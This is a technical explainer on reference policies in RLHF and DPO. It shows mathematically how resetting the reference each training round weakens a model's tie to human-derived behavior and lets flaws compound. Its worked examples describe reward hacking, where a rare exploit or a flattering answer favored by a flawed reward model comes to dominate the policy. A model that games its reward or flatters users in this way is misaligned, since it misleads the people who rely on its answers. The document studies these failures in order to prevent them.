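# Resetting the Reference Policy in Iterative Training: How the Link to Human Behavior Weakens

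## What a reference policy is and how it ties a model to human behavior

A reference policy is a frozen copy of a language model that developers keep while they continue training the model. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system with scores instead of examples to copy. A language model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. During training, developers compare the trained policy's probabilities with the reference's and subtract a larger penalty from the score the further the two diverge. The reference is usually the model after it has learned to reproduce responses that people wrote, so staying close to it is an indirect way of staying close to how people write and answer.

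### From text to a reward

Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its weights until it predicts each next token as well as it can. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that this is the same as minimizing a KL divergence from the text to the model. For two probability distributions p and q,

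KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and KL(p, q) generally differs from KL(q, p).

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of what looks like web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replied in two sentences.

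Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies much of that difference. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. To build InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The resulting SFT model became the reference. In what follows, π_0 denotes an original reference model of this kind.

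Demonstrations show one good response but do not show how much worse another would be, so Ouyang and colleagues also had the contractors rank between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. From these pairs they trained a reward model, a network that gives response y to prompt x a number r(x, y), under the Bradley–Terry assumption about choices:

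P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward lead of 1 thus corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the response. The fit was rough. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward is a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough for it will find responses that score well but that people don't want.

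### The penalized objective and its solution

The reference enters at this point. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_(y∼π)[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses, multiplied by the penalty weight β, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective as much as losing β units of reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for human-preference rewards and for verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test on code, and changes only the source of r.

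The best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation takes three steps. Write the objective as −β times the average of log π − log π_ref − r/β. Combine the last two terms into the logarithm of π_ref · exp(r/β), and divide that product by its sum over all responses, Z(x), so that it becomes a probability distribution, π*. What remains is J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). The first part does not depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at π = π*:

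π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. The *Bayesian Lens* paper treats this as a generalized Bayesian update, with the reference as prior and the reward as evidence.

A small example with invented numbers shows what β does. Suppose the reference gives a prompt only three possible responses.

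| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Solution at β = 1 | Solution at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Longer answer with steps | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Long answer that flatters the user | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| KL from the reference | | | 0.25 nats | 1.11 nats |

If the reward model is wrong to score flattery highly, the reference is the only part of the objective that limits the effect of that error. Halving β raises the frequency of the flattering answer from about one response in five to one in two.

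Two properties of the formula matter for the link to human behavior. First, responses with equal reward keep the proportions they had in the reference. If a checker gives 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of being correct by e^(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities among correct solutions unchanged. Whether a correct proof is written in readable English or private shorthand then depends, at the optimum, entirely on the reference. Second, a response that the reference makes a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by 13.8β. That is a large gap at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is only 1.4 points, and a flawed reward model may well make an error of that size.

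The order of the arguments in KL(π, π_ref) also matters. A policy that puts half its probability on a response with a reference probability of one in a million, and distributes the rest as the reference would, has a divergence of 6.2 nats. A policy that drops half of what the reference would have produced has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore strongly discourages adding behavior that the reference almost never shows but only weakly discourages losing behavior that it does show, so a policy can become much narrower than its human-derived starting point while incurring little penalty.

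This describes the exact optimum, π*. A trained policy can differ noticeably from π* because real algorithms optimize approximations of the objective and developers may stop training before it converges.

### The reference inside the DPO loss

Until 2023 the standard way to pursue this objective was to train a reward model and then run RL against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both steps by solving the formula above for the reward:

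r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Any policy, paired with a reference, therefore implies a reward. The awkward term Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so Z(x) cancels. With y_w as the preferred and y_l as the rejected response, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

L = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

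The loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, with no separate penalty term. When training starts with π equal to π_ref, both ratios are 1 and the implied probability of choosing the preferred response is 50%. If training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 2 nats and lowers the rejected response's by 3, the implied probability is 62% at β = 0.1 but only 51% at β = 0.01. With a small β, the policy therefore moves much further from the reference before the loss levels off.

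Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how sensitive DPO is to β. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models at several values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses. The model based on Mistral rose from 7.57 before DPO to 16.25 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. The Tulu 2 model peaked at 10.46 with β = 0.02, dropped below its starting score at 0.01, and degenerated at 0.005. In both cases, the best β was close to values at which scores fell. Results from two small models and an AI judge don't establish where scores would start to fall for other systems, but the pattern agrees with what Rafailov and colleagues found when they removed DPO's weighting of examples, which is that a preference loss without enough restraint can ruin the model.

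Unlike the RL version, DPO also doesn't directly restrain the policy on responses outside the dataset. Its loss computes the ratios only on responses in the dataset, while the penalty in J(π) applies to whatever the policy currently produces.

### What the reference is for

Developers use the frozen reference model for several purposes, one of which is to preserve everything that the reward does not specify, such as grammar, staying in the user's language, and a sense of what a sensible reply looks like. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) lists maintaining linguistic competence as one purpose of the KL penalty, along with preventing reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways that nobody wanted. Some evidence suggests that distance from the initial policy is the right thing to control. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues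 in which the KL divergence between initial and trained policies, measured on data from the new task, closely tracked the loss of older skills (R² = 0.96). However, InstructGPT models trained with a penalty toward the SFT model still did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss only by mixing in further training on pretraining text.

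Another purpose of the reference policy is to keep the trained policy where the reward model is accurate. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of responses that came mostly from the SFT model. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward. This purpose mostly disappears when a reliable program checks the responses, because there is no learned reward model to exploit.

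The last purpose of a reference policy is to keep training stable, and the collapse of the Tulu 2 model shows why this is needed. A reference need not be derived from human behavior to do this. A copy of the previous iteration's policy can stabilize training as well as π_0 can, perhaps better. Combined with new comparisons of recent responses, it may also keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. But it carries human behavior only to the extent that the previous policy retained it. Training can therefore look stable after the reference is replaced, even as the link to human behavior that a safety argument relies on weakens.

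### The reference and PPO's "old policy"

RL training uses a second frozen model, which readers of training code often confuse with the reference. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, samples a batch of responses, takes several gradient steps on that batch, and then samples again. The model that produced the batch is the "old policy". For each token, PPO computes the ratio of the current probability to the old one, and it switches off the gradient once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that training favors. This is meant to keep the policy from changing too much in a single update on data sampled from an earlier version.

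Wang and colleagues distinguish the reference policy from PPO's old policy by how long each stays fixed. The reference stays frozen after SFT, while PPO refreshes the old policy at every iteration. Limiting each update still allows a large total change. With a clipping range of ε = 0.2, a token whose probability rises by the full 20% in each of ten successive iterations becomes about six times as likely. In InstructGPT, clipping limited each step, and a separate penalty limited the total drift from the SFT model.

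Some recent methods use the same model to generate responses and to serve as the reference. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, addresses the training of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, where responses arrive late and from slightly outdated checkpoints. Zhang uses the checkpoint that generated each response as the reference for that response. The exponential solution is unchanged, and developers no longer need to store a separate reference model. However, the reference now moves forward with every new checkpoint, and π_0 does not appear in the objective. *GIST* (2026), a method for selecting training data for verifiable rewards, instead keeps the initial policy as the reference throughout. The formula is almost the same in both papers, so to judge how firmly a method ties the policy to its origin, a reader has to find out which model π_ref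 refers to, and for how long.

### How human the reference is

Even a reference policy that never changes reflects human behavior only partly. Pretraining text is mostly human, although text gathered from the web in recent years also contains model output. The gap between the reference and general human behavior grows at the SFT stage. InstructGPT's human demonstrations came from only about 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked on material that was more than 96% English. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

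Many later models learned their style of answering from other models. Lambert describes two common ways to build a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Developers either run RL at large scale or use distillation, which means fine-tuning on the outputs of a model that has already been through such RL. The public OpenThoughts dataset consists of 1.2 million examples distilled from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. An SFT model built by distillation can serve as π_0, but it imitates a policy that another developer's reward has already moved away from human text. KL divergence from π_0 does not measure that earlier movement, because it starts at zero. In its work on R1, DeepSeek instead ran RL directly on a base model without supervised reasoning data, so the starting policy was fit only to pretraining text.

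The reward does not have to come from human judgments. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained on 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. When an AI makes the comparisons or a program judges the outputs, the reference may be the only part of the objective that derives from human behavior, which makes the choice of reference much more important.

### One round, and the moment of replacement

Iterative training runs in rounds. At the start of a round, the developers fix a reference policy and sample responses from the current policy. People, an AI judge or a checking program then score or compare the responses. The developers train the policy on the results, computing the penalty (or the DPO ratios) against the fixed reference, and obtain a new policy, π_1. For the next round, they can keep the same reference or replace it with a copy of π_1, which is a hard reset. This choice is easy to miss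 because it can be a single line in a training script.

A team can collect new data without changing the reference. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could keep repeating data collection and policy training, gathering comparisons on the latest policy, while their penalty still used the SFT model as its reference. But for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recommended that the reference match the model that produced the pairs, so a team that samples new pairs each round has a technical reason to reset the reference each round.

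After a reset, the penalty in the second round is KL(π, π_1), so the exponential reweighting applies to probabilities that the first round already reweighted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows algebraically that, under an unchanged reward, k such rounds have the same exact solution as one round with the penalty weight cut to β/k. The divergence can be small in every round, and each reference can be close to the one before it, but these per-round divergences don't measure how much of the link to human behavior is left after ten or fifty replacements.

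## Calculating how far repeated resets can move a policy

When every round of training reaches its exact optimum, a few lines of algebra give the policy after any number of hard resets. Let r_t be the reward in round t and π_t the policy at the end of that round, and keep β the same throughout. For the first round, the exponential solution is

π_1(y|x) = π_0(y|x) · exp( r_1(x, y)/β ) / Z_1(x).

After a hard reset π_1 is the reference, so the second round ends at

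π_2(y|x) = π_1(y|x) · exp( r_2(x, y)/β ) / Z_2(x) = π_0(y|x) · exp( (r_1(x, y) + r_2(x, y))/β ) / ( Z_1(x) · Z_2(x) ).

Exponentials multiply, so the rewards add. Z_1 and Z_2 depend on the prompt but not on the response, so they rescale all responses to a prompt by the same factor. Each further round adds one more reward to the exponent. After T rounds, which contain T − 1 resets,

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)/β ),

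where ∝ means equal up to a factor that is the same for every response to the prompt. If the reward never changes, the exponent is T·r/β, which is r divided by β/T, and a single round with penalty weight β/T has exactly that solution. Twenty rounds at β = 1 and one round at β = 0.05 therefore end at the same policy, although the developers of the twenty-round run never set β below 1.

The objective shows what happens to the penalty. For any policy π, the definition of π_1 gives

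KL(π, π_1) = KL(π, π_0) − E_π[r_1]/β + log Z_1.

Substituting this into the second round's objective turns it into

E_π[r_1 + r_2] − β · KL(π, π_0) − β · log Z_1.

The penalty toward π_0 keeps its full strength, but it is now weighed against two rounds of reward. After T rounds on one reward, it is weighed against T times that reward. This version of the argument applies to every policy π, including the limited set a particular network can represent, as long as the earlier rounds reached their exact optima.

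*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that the β/T rule from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also holds for image generators, whose developers may copy the current model into the reference after every epoch. As the epochs accumulate, probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. π_0 then determines only how probability is divided among outputs that tie for the highest reward.

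The β/T rule also holds for agents. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, study models that solve a problem over several turns by writing code and reading its output. At each turn the best policy is again the reference times an exponential, but the exponent contains the expected value of an action, net of later penalties, instead of the reward. That value depends on the reference, so a reset changes it. The rule still holds because the log-ratios of π_1 to π_0, added up over a whole attempt, equal the reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt, plus terms for chance variation in the tool outputs. Those last terms average to zero under any policy, so a second round again has the same effect as doubling the reward while keeping one penalty.

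Xiong and colleagues use the choice of reference to control how strongly training is regularized. If the reference stays fixed at π_0, training searches for a policy within a limited KL divergence of the SFT model. If the reference is replaced at every iteration, each update is still limited, but the cumulative update can leave that region. They treat this second case as optimizing the reward with no penalty, which is consistent with β/T going to zero as T grows.

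Some researchers use the equivalence on purpose. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) splits one large reweighting, exp(λr), into N successive reweightings by exp(λr/N), because each small step allows a simple approximation that would fail for the large one. The target distribution is the same for any N, and in a test on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, the method recovered it with 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps. Training took about 35 seconds with 20 steps and 356 seconds with 200.

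### What a fixed reference limits

With a fixed reference, the exact solution obeys two limits that hold however many rounds the developers run.

One limits the KL divergence. The optimum π* scores at least as well on the penalized objective as π_0 does, and π_0 pays no penalty. Therefore E_π*[r] − β · KL(π*, π_0) ≥ E_π0[r], and rearranging gives

KL(π*, π_0) ≤ Δr/β,

where Δr is the gain in average reward. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use this bound to argue that a stage of preference training changes how a model retrieves facts without erasing many of them. The bound is loose by a known amount: KL(π*, π_0) and KL(π_0, π*) add up to exactly Δr/β.

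The other bound limits how much the probability of a single response can change in one round. The round's optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β)/Z. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses, so it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely, and by the same reasoning none becomes less likely by more than that factor. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this to rewards between −R_max and R_max, where R is 2R_max. They use the resulting interval to set the clipping thresholds of a PPO variant, so that clipping never excludes the round's optimum.

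Resets loosen both limits. Each round can multiply a probability by up to exp(R/β), so T rounds can multiply it by up to exp(T·R/β). If the reward stays the same across rounds, the KL limit becomes T·Δr/β, where Δr is now the total gain over all rounds. At R = 1 and β = 1, a response can become at most about 2.7 times as likely with a fixed reference, about 22,000 times as likely after ten rounds with resets, and about 485 million times as likely after twenty.

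If the reward stays the same, the cumulative divergence levels off because no probability can exceed 1. Its ceiling is log(1/p), where p is the total probability that π_0 gives to the top-scoring responses. If p is one in a million, the ceiling is 13.8 nats. The ceiling can be much higher for long text. If π_0 gives the tokens of a 500-token response an average log-probability of −1, a policy that always produces that response has a divergence of 500 nats.

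### A rare exploit over two rounds

Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one kind of response a reward of 10, while every other response gets 0. The reference π_0 produces this exploit once in a million responses, and β is 1.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the exploit's probability divided by the probability of everything else. The odds start at about 10⁻⁶, and each exact round multiplies the odds under that round's reference by e^10, or about 22,026. After the first round, the odds are 0.0220, so the exploit's probability is 0.0220/1.0220, or about 2.2%.

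If developers keep π_0 as the reference, the second round has the same objective and the same optimum, so the exploit's probability stays at 2.2% in that round and every later one. If they reset the reference, the second round multiplies the odds by 22,026 again, to about 485, which is a probability of 485/486, or 99.8%.

Since log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, KL(π*, π_ref) is the average of r/β under π* minus log Z. In the first round, the average is 0.2155 and log Z is 0.0218, so the divergence is 0.19 nats. In the second round, after a reset, the average is 9.98 and log Z is 6.16, so the divergence is 3.8 nats. When the second-round policy is measured from π_0, the exponent is 20 instead of 10. The average exponent is then 19.96 and log Z is 6.19, so the divergence is 13.8 nats.

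| Policy | Exploit's probability | KL from the previous policy | KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 0.0001% | | 0 |
| After round 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats | 0.19 nats |
| After round 2, reference fixed | 2.2% | 0 | 0.19 nats |
| After round 2, reference reset | 99.8% | 3.8 nats | 13.8 nats |

A developer who looked at the second round's divergence would see 3.8 nats and probably investigate. Per-round divergence gives a much weaker warning when the flaw is smaller. If the exploit's advantage is 1 instead of 10, each round multiplies its odds by e, and the policy follows the same path ten times more slowly. The exploit's probability reaches 2.2% after round 10, passes one half in round 14, and reaches 99.8% after round 20. No single round has a divergence above 0.12 nats, and all twenty per-round divergences add up to only 0.50 nats. The cumulative divergence from the original reference is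 again 13.8 nats.

In general, the exploit overtakes everything else after about β · log(1/p)/a rounds, where p is its original probability and a is its reward advantage. An exploit that is ten times rarer takes only 2.3·β/a more rounds, so rarity in the human-derived model offers limited protection once developers start resetting the reference.

In a related result, Huang and colleagues show that with exact rounds, the average reward after T rounds falls short of the highest possible by at most β · log(C)/T, where C is the average over prompts of one divided by the base model's probability of giving a top-scoring response. They assume developers want to maximize the reward, which makes the result a reason to reset. But when the top-scoring response to a prompt is an exploit that the base model gives one time in a million, C is a million for that prompt, log C is 13.8, and the same inequality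 limits how long training can take to find the exploit.

### Why small steps do not add up simply

In the example, the per-round divergences of 0.19 and 3.8 come to 4.0 nats, while the policy is 13.8 nats from π_0. The difference has an exact expression. For two exact rounds,

KL(π_2, π_0) = KL(π_2, π_1) + KL(π_1, π_0) + ( E_π2[r_1] − E_π1[r_1] )/β.

The last term is the second round's increase in the average of the first round's reward, divided by β. Here it is (9.979 − 0.216)/1, or 9.76 nats, which is most of the total. If the reward stays the same across rounds, this term is never negative, because no round lowers the average reward. Its weight in round t is t − 1, because the reference already includes that reward from t − 1 earlier rounds.

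The sum of the per-round divergences has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Each round obeys KL(π_t, π_(t−1)) ≤ (reward gain in round t)/β. If the reward function stays the same, the gains add up to the total gain, which cannot exceed R, so the divergences cannot add up to more than R/β. With R = 1 and β = 1, the per-round divergences in a developer's log would total at most 1 nat even after a thousand rounds. The developer could infer almost nothing from that total about the distance from π_0.

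The growth is easy to compute for a normal distribution. Suppose a policy outputs a single number y, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean that starts at 0, and the reward rises by 0.1β for each unit increase in y. Each round's exact solution multiplies the density by exp(0.1·y), which raises the mean by 0.1 and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means d apart is d²/2, so the divergence in each round is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats.

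After 50 rounds the mean is 5, and the divergence from the starting policy is 5²/2 = 12.5 nats, while the 50 per-round divergences add up to 0.25 nats. The starting policy gives a number above 5 about three times in ten million draws, and the final policy does so half the time. Because this reward has no upper limit, the divergence from the starting policy keeps growing with the square of the number of rounds, to 50 nats after 100 rounds and 1,250 after 500.

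If rewards are confined to a range R, their variance is at most R²/4, so the divergence after one exact round is at most R²/(8β²). For T rounds, β becomes β/T, which multiplies this limit by T². When steps are small, the T² limit is at first tighter than the limit that grows in proportion to T. As rounds accumulate, the second limit becomes tighter, and eventually the policy has no better responses to move to.

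The normal distribution also shows why the cumulative divergence can't be calculated from the per-round divergences alone. Suppose the output is a list of 50 independent numbers and each round's reward shifts a different one. Every round still has a divergence of 0.005 nats, but the cumulative divergence is 0.25, the sum of the per-round values. If instead the reward for a single number alternates between favoring high and low values, the policy returns to its starting point after 50 rounds and the cumulative divergence is 0. These two runs and the earlier one would have identical logs of per-round divergence. The cumulative divergence also depends on the direction of the steps, and a reward that stays the same, or keeps the same flaw, pushes in the same direction every round.

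### Chaining the rounds with total variation

Developers who have only per-round divergences can still derive a valid bound by changing the measure of distance. The total variation between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. It runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from π_0 to π_T is at most the sum of the distances covered in each round. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Yamamoto and Kawahara also use, states that total variation is at most the square root of KL/2. Together these give

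TV(π_T, π_0) ≤ √(KL_1/2) + √(KL_2/2) + … + √(KL_T/2),

where KL_t is the divergence in round t. The square roots make the bound grow quickly. A round of 0.02 nats contributes √0.01, which is 0.1. After ten such rounds the bound is 1, the largest value total variation can take, and it excludes nothing.

Applying Pinsker's inequality directly to the cumulative divergence gives the same empty bound. For the normal distribution with its mean moving steadily upward, 0.02 nats per round is a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and ten rounds produce a cumulative divergence of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation by √1 = 1, which it can never exceed anyway. The true total variation at that point is 0.68, so the policies have in fact moved far apart.

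Even when the total variation bound is below 1, it is too coarse for rare behavior. A total variation of 0.1 allows the probability of a harmful response to rise from almost zero to 10%. KL divergence limits such increases more tightly. If a behavior starts at a probability of one in a million, a single round of 0.02 nats can raise it to at most about 0.3%.

Resets remove most of this protection. If the reference is reset each round and 0.02 nats are used on the behavior every time, its probability reaches 1.9% after two rounds, 5.2% after three, 17% after five and 63% after ten. A fixed reference with a limit of 0.2 nats, the same total over ten rounds, would hold it to 2.2%. A developer who enforces a strict trust region in every round but never measures divergence from π_0 therefore cannot rule out that a one-in-a-million behavior now occurs most of the time after ten rounds.

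At low penalty weights, a fixed reference may not yield a useful bound either. Yamamoto and Kawahara assume that the share of stored facts a model loses is at most proportional to the total variation, which they bound by combining Pinsker's inequality with KL ≤ Δr/β. At the β = 0.1 used in their experiments, this bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the average reward rises by less than 0.2. Training near the reference may still preserve knowledge, as they argue, and they report almost no loss on general benchmarks, which they describe as corroboration, not proof.

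### Where the algebra stops applying

Trained policies never match the exact optimum, and resets change what happens to the mismatch. Let e_t(y) be the error of round t for response y, meaning the logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by that of the round's exact optimum. With resets every error becomes part of the next reference, and the result is

π_T ∝ π_0 · exp( (r_1 + … + r_T)/β + e_1 + … + e_T ).

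With a fixed reference, the target in each round doesn't depend on earlier policies, so only the last round's error remains if the developers train that round well. With resets, errors can accumulate across rounds. If the optimizer raises the log-odds of some style by 0.2 nats in every round, for reasons unrelated to the reward, 25 rounds with resets multiply the odds of that style by e^5, about 150.

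Developers can translate such errors into reward. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also proves that the objective falls below its maximum by exactly β · KL(π, π*), so a policy whose objective is δ below the maximum is δ/β nats from the optimum. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 in the objective means 0.1 nats. Huang and colleagues calculate that their result on exact resets still holds almost unchanged if the trained policy is within 1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)) nats of each round's optimum. For C = 10 and T = 10 rounds, that is about five millionths of a nat. This is a sufficient condition, and real training may tolerate much larger errors, but the T² is there because errors compound from round to round.

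Actual drift can be smaller or larger than T·r/β predicts. It is smaller when developers stop each round early, and it can be larger when they train for too long. Yamamoto and Kawahara warn that a trained policy can overshoot the optimum, and they attribute a late drop in accuracy in their own runs to this. The limits for a fixed reference apply to π*, so an overshooting policy can exceed them too. A fixed reference at least opposes the overshoot in the next round, while a reset makes the overshot policy the new starting point. Two training procedures with the same optimum can also give different results before they reach it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments in which runs with resets reached a higher true reward than the β/T rule would suggest.

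Limited data also makes practice differ from the formula. The exact solution reweights every possible response, but training only uses rewards for sampled responses. A batch of 100,000 responses from π_0 has about a 10% chance of containing a one-in-a-million exploit. If the exploit doesn't appear, its probability changes only as a side effect of what the network learns from other responses, so the worked example overstates how fast the exploit grows in the first round. This delays the exploit but does not reliably prevent it. Rounds that raise the probability of similar responses, or a single lucky sample, can make the exploit common enough to appear in every batch, and from then on the formula predicts its growth much better.

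The rewards may also change between rounds, as when developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons. The sum in the exponent covers this case too, and it shows that resetting the reference preserves the effects of earlier rewards, which the β/T rule does not show. Suppose the exploit is at 2.2% after round one, and the new reward model scores it 0, the same as everything else. With π_0 as the reference, the exploit drops back to one in a million, because the optimum depends only on π_0 and the current reward. With π_1 as the reference, it stays at 2.2%, because the old mistake is now part of the reference. The new reward model would have to score the exploit 10 points below other responses to undo the mistake completely. A score of −5 would leave the exploit about 150 times as common as it was in π_0.

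New comparisons make such a correction possible, since 1,000 responses from π_1 contain about 22 examples of the exploit for labelers to reject. How far errors accumulate then depends on whether they repeat. If the reward model's error on a response were independent from round to round with a standard deviation of s, the total error in the exponent would have a standard deviation of s·√T/β, or 5s/β after 25 rounds. An error of size s that is the same every round adds up to s·T/β, or 25s/β. Labelers who share a preference for confident answers will show it in every new set of comparisons, so retraining the reward model on their choices will not remove this error.

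## Deciding whether to keep the reference fixed or reset it

The choice between a fixed and a moving reference also determines what the run optimizes. For the math agents of Xiong and colleagues, training with a fixed reference maximizes the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the SFT model, while replacing the reference at every iteration in effect maximizes the reward alone. The rest of their algorithm is the same in both cases.

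They considered the unpenalized target because the reward in math can be a check of the final answer, which is easier to interpret than a reward model's score for a chat response. The check is still imperfect, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But they also cited earlier work in which a stronger penalty reduced overfitting and forgetting on tasks outside the training domain. They therefore expected the moving reference to do better on problems like those in training and the fixed reference to do better elsewhere.

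Their 2024 experiments supported the first half, because the moving reference did better on in-domain test sets. The whole iterative method raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Those gains are relative to the SFT model, so they don't measure how much the choice of reference contributed.

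### How training can lose its best responses

The theoretical case for resets rests on how quickly training can find the best responses. Huang and colleagues analyze REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and many later methods. REINFORCE samples responses from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. If the policy stores a separate score, or logit, for every possible response, the average update to the logit of response y is

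learning rate × π(y) × ( r(y) − J ),

where J is the policy's current average reward. The factor π(y) causes the trouble. A response that the policy rarely gives receives a small update even if it is the best one available.

In a made-up example, a policy gives the best response (reward 1) 10% of the time, a near miss (reward 0.9) 60% of the time, and each of thirty wrong answers (reward 0) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.64. The best response's logit rises in proportion to 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036, and the near miss's rises in proportion to 0.60 × 0.26 = 0.156, more than four times as fast. After one update at a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward rises to 0.645, but the best response's probability falls to 9.9%. If the updates continue, the best response's probability falls below 1% while the average reward rises above 0.88.

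After the wrong answers are gone, the two remaining responses differ in reward by only 0.1. If the best response has a probability of 0.1% by then, it needs about 25,000 more updates to become common again. At 0.01%, it would need about 250,000. The reward curve would rise quickly and then plateau for a long time, so someone watching it might well conclude that training had finished.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Coverage is the quantity C from their bound on exact resets, roughly the number of samples needed to get a top-scoring response, so lower is better. They prove that for some problem with a single prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a starting coverage of at most 6, REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to get within ε of the highest reward and stay there. During training, the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small even though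 the reward keeps rising. The result holds for exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes the collapse. Sampling a few responses from the starting model and keeping the highest-scoring one would solve the same problem.

The theorem proves that a bad case exists, using one the authors constructed for the proof. They expect collapse to persist in large models with noisy gradients, but the theorem doesn't establish how often it happens there.

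### Why a weak penalty does not prevent it

The proof covers every penalty weight, including zero. A penalty toward the base model doesn't protect the best response in the first update, even though the base model gives that response fairly often. The policy starts out equal to the reference, where the penalty has zero gradient, so the near miss gains on the best response exactly as it would without a penalty.

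The penalty must also be weak for training to change the policy much. In the example, the near miss is six times as common as the best response under the reference, and with β = 1 and a fixed reference, it is still more than five times as common under the optimal policy. For the best response to become ten times as common as the near miss, β must be about 0.024. At that weight, if the best response has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, the penalty adds 0.024 × log(100), or about 0.11, to its effective reward. This roughly doubles its reward advantage over the near miss, but the update is still multiplied by the best response's probability of 0.001. Huang and colleagues observe the same in their construction, where the penalty noticeably counteracts the decline only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

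Resets allow a strong penalty without that drawback. If β = 1 and the reference is reset after each exactly optimized round, every round multiplies the odds of the best response against the near miss by e^0.1. The best response overtakes the near miss after 18 rounds and is ten times as common as it after 41. Its probability never falls, because the response with the highest reward always gets the largest multiplier.

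Researchers in optimization call this procedure mirror descent, which repeatedly maximizes the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. Huang and colleagues solve each round only approximately and call this version Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). If every round ends close enough to its optimum, the shortfall in reward after T rounds is at most β · log(2C)/T, almost the same as with exact rounds. For C = 6 and β = 1, this guarantees a reward within 0.01 of the maximum after 249 rounds. They also prove that, on most prompts, every policy along the way gives a top-scoring response at least half as often as the base model did. This holds for at least 72% of prompts over ten rounds and 79% over a hundred.

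### What the guarantee assumes

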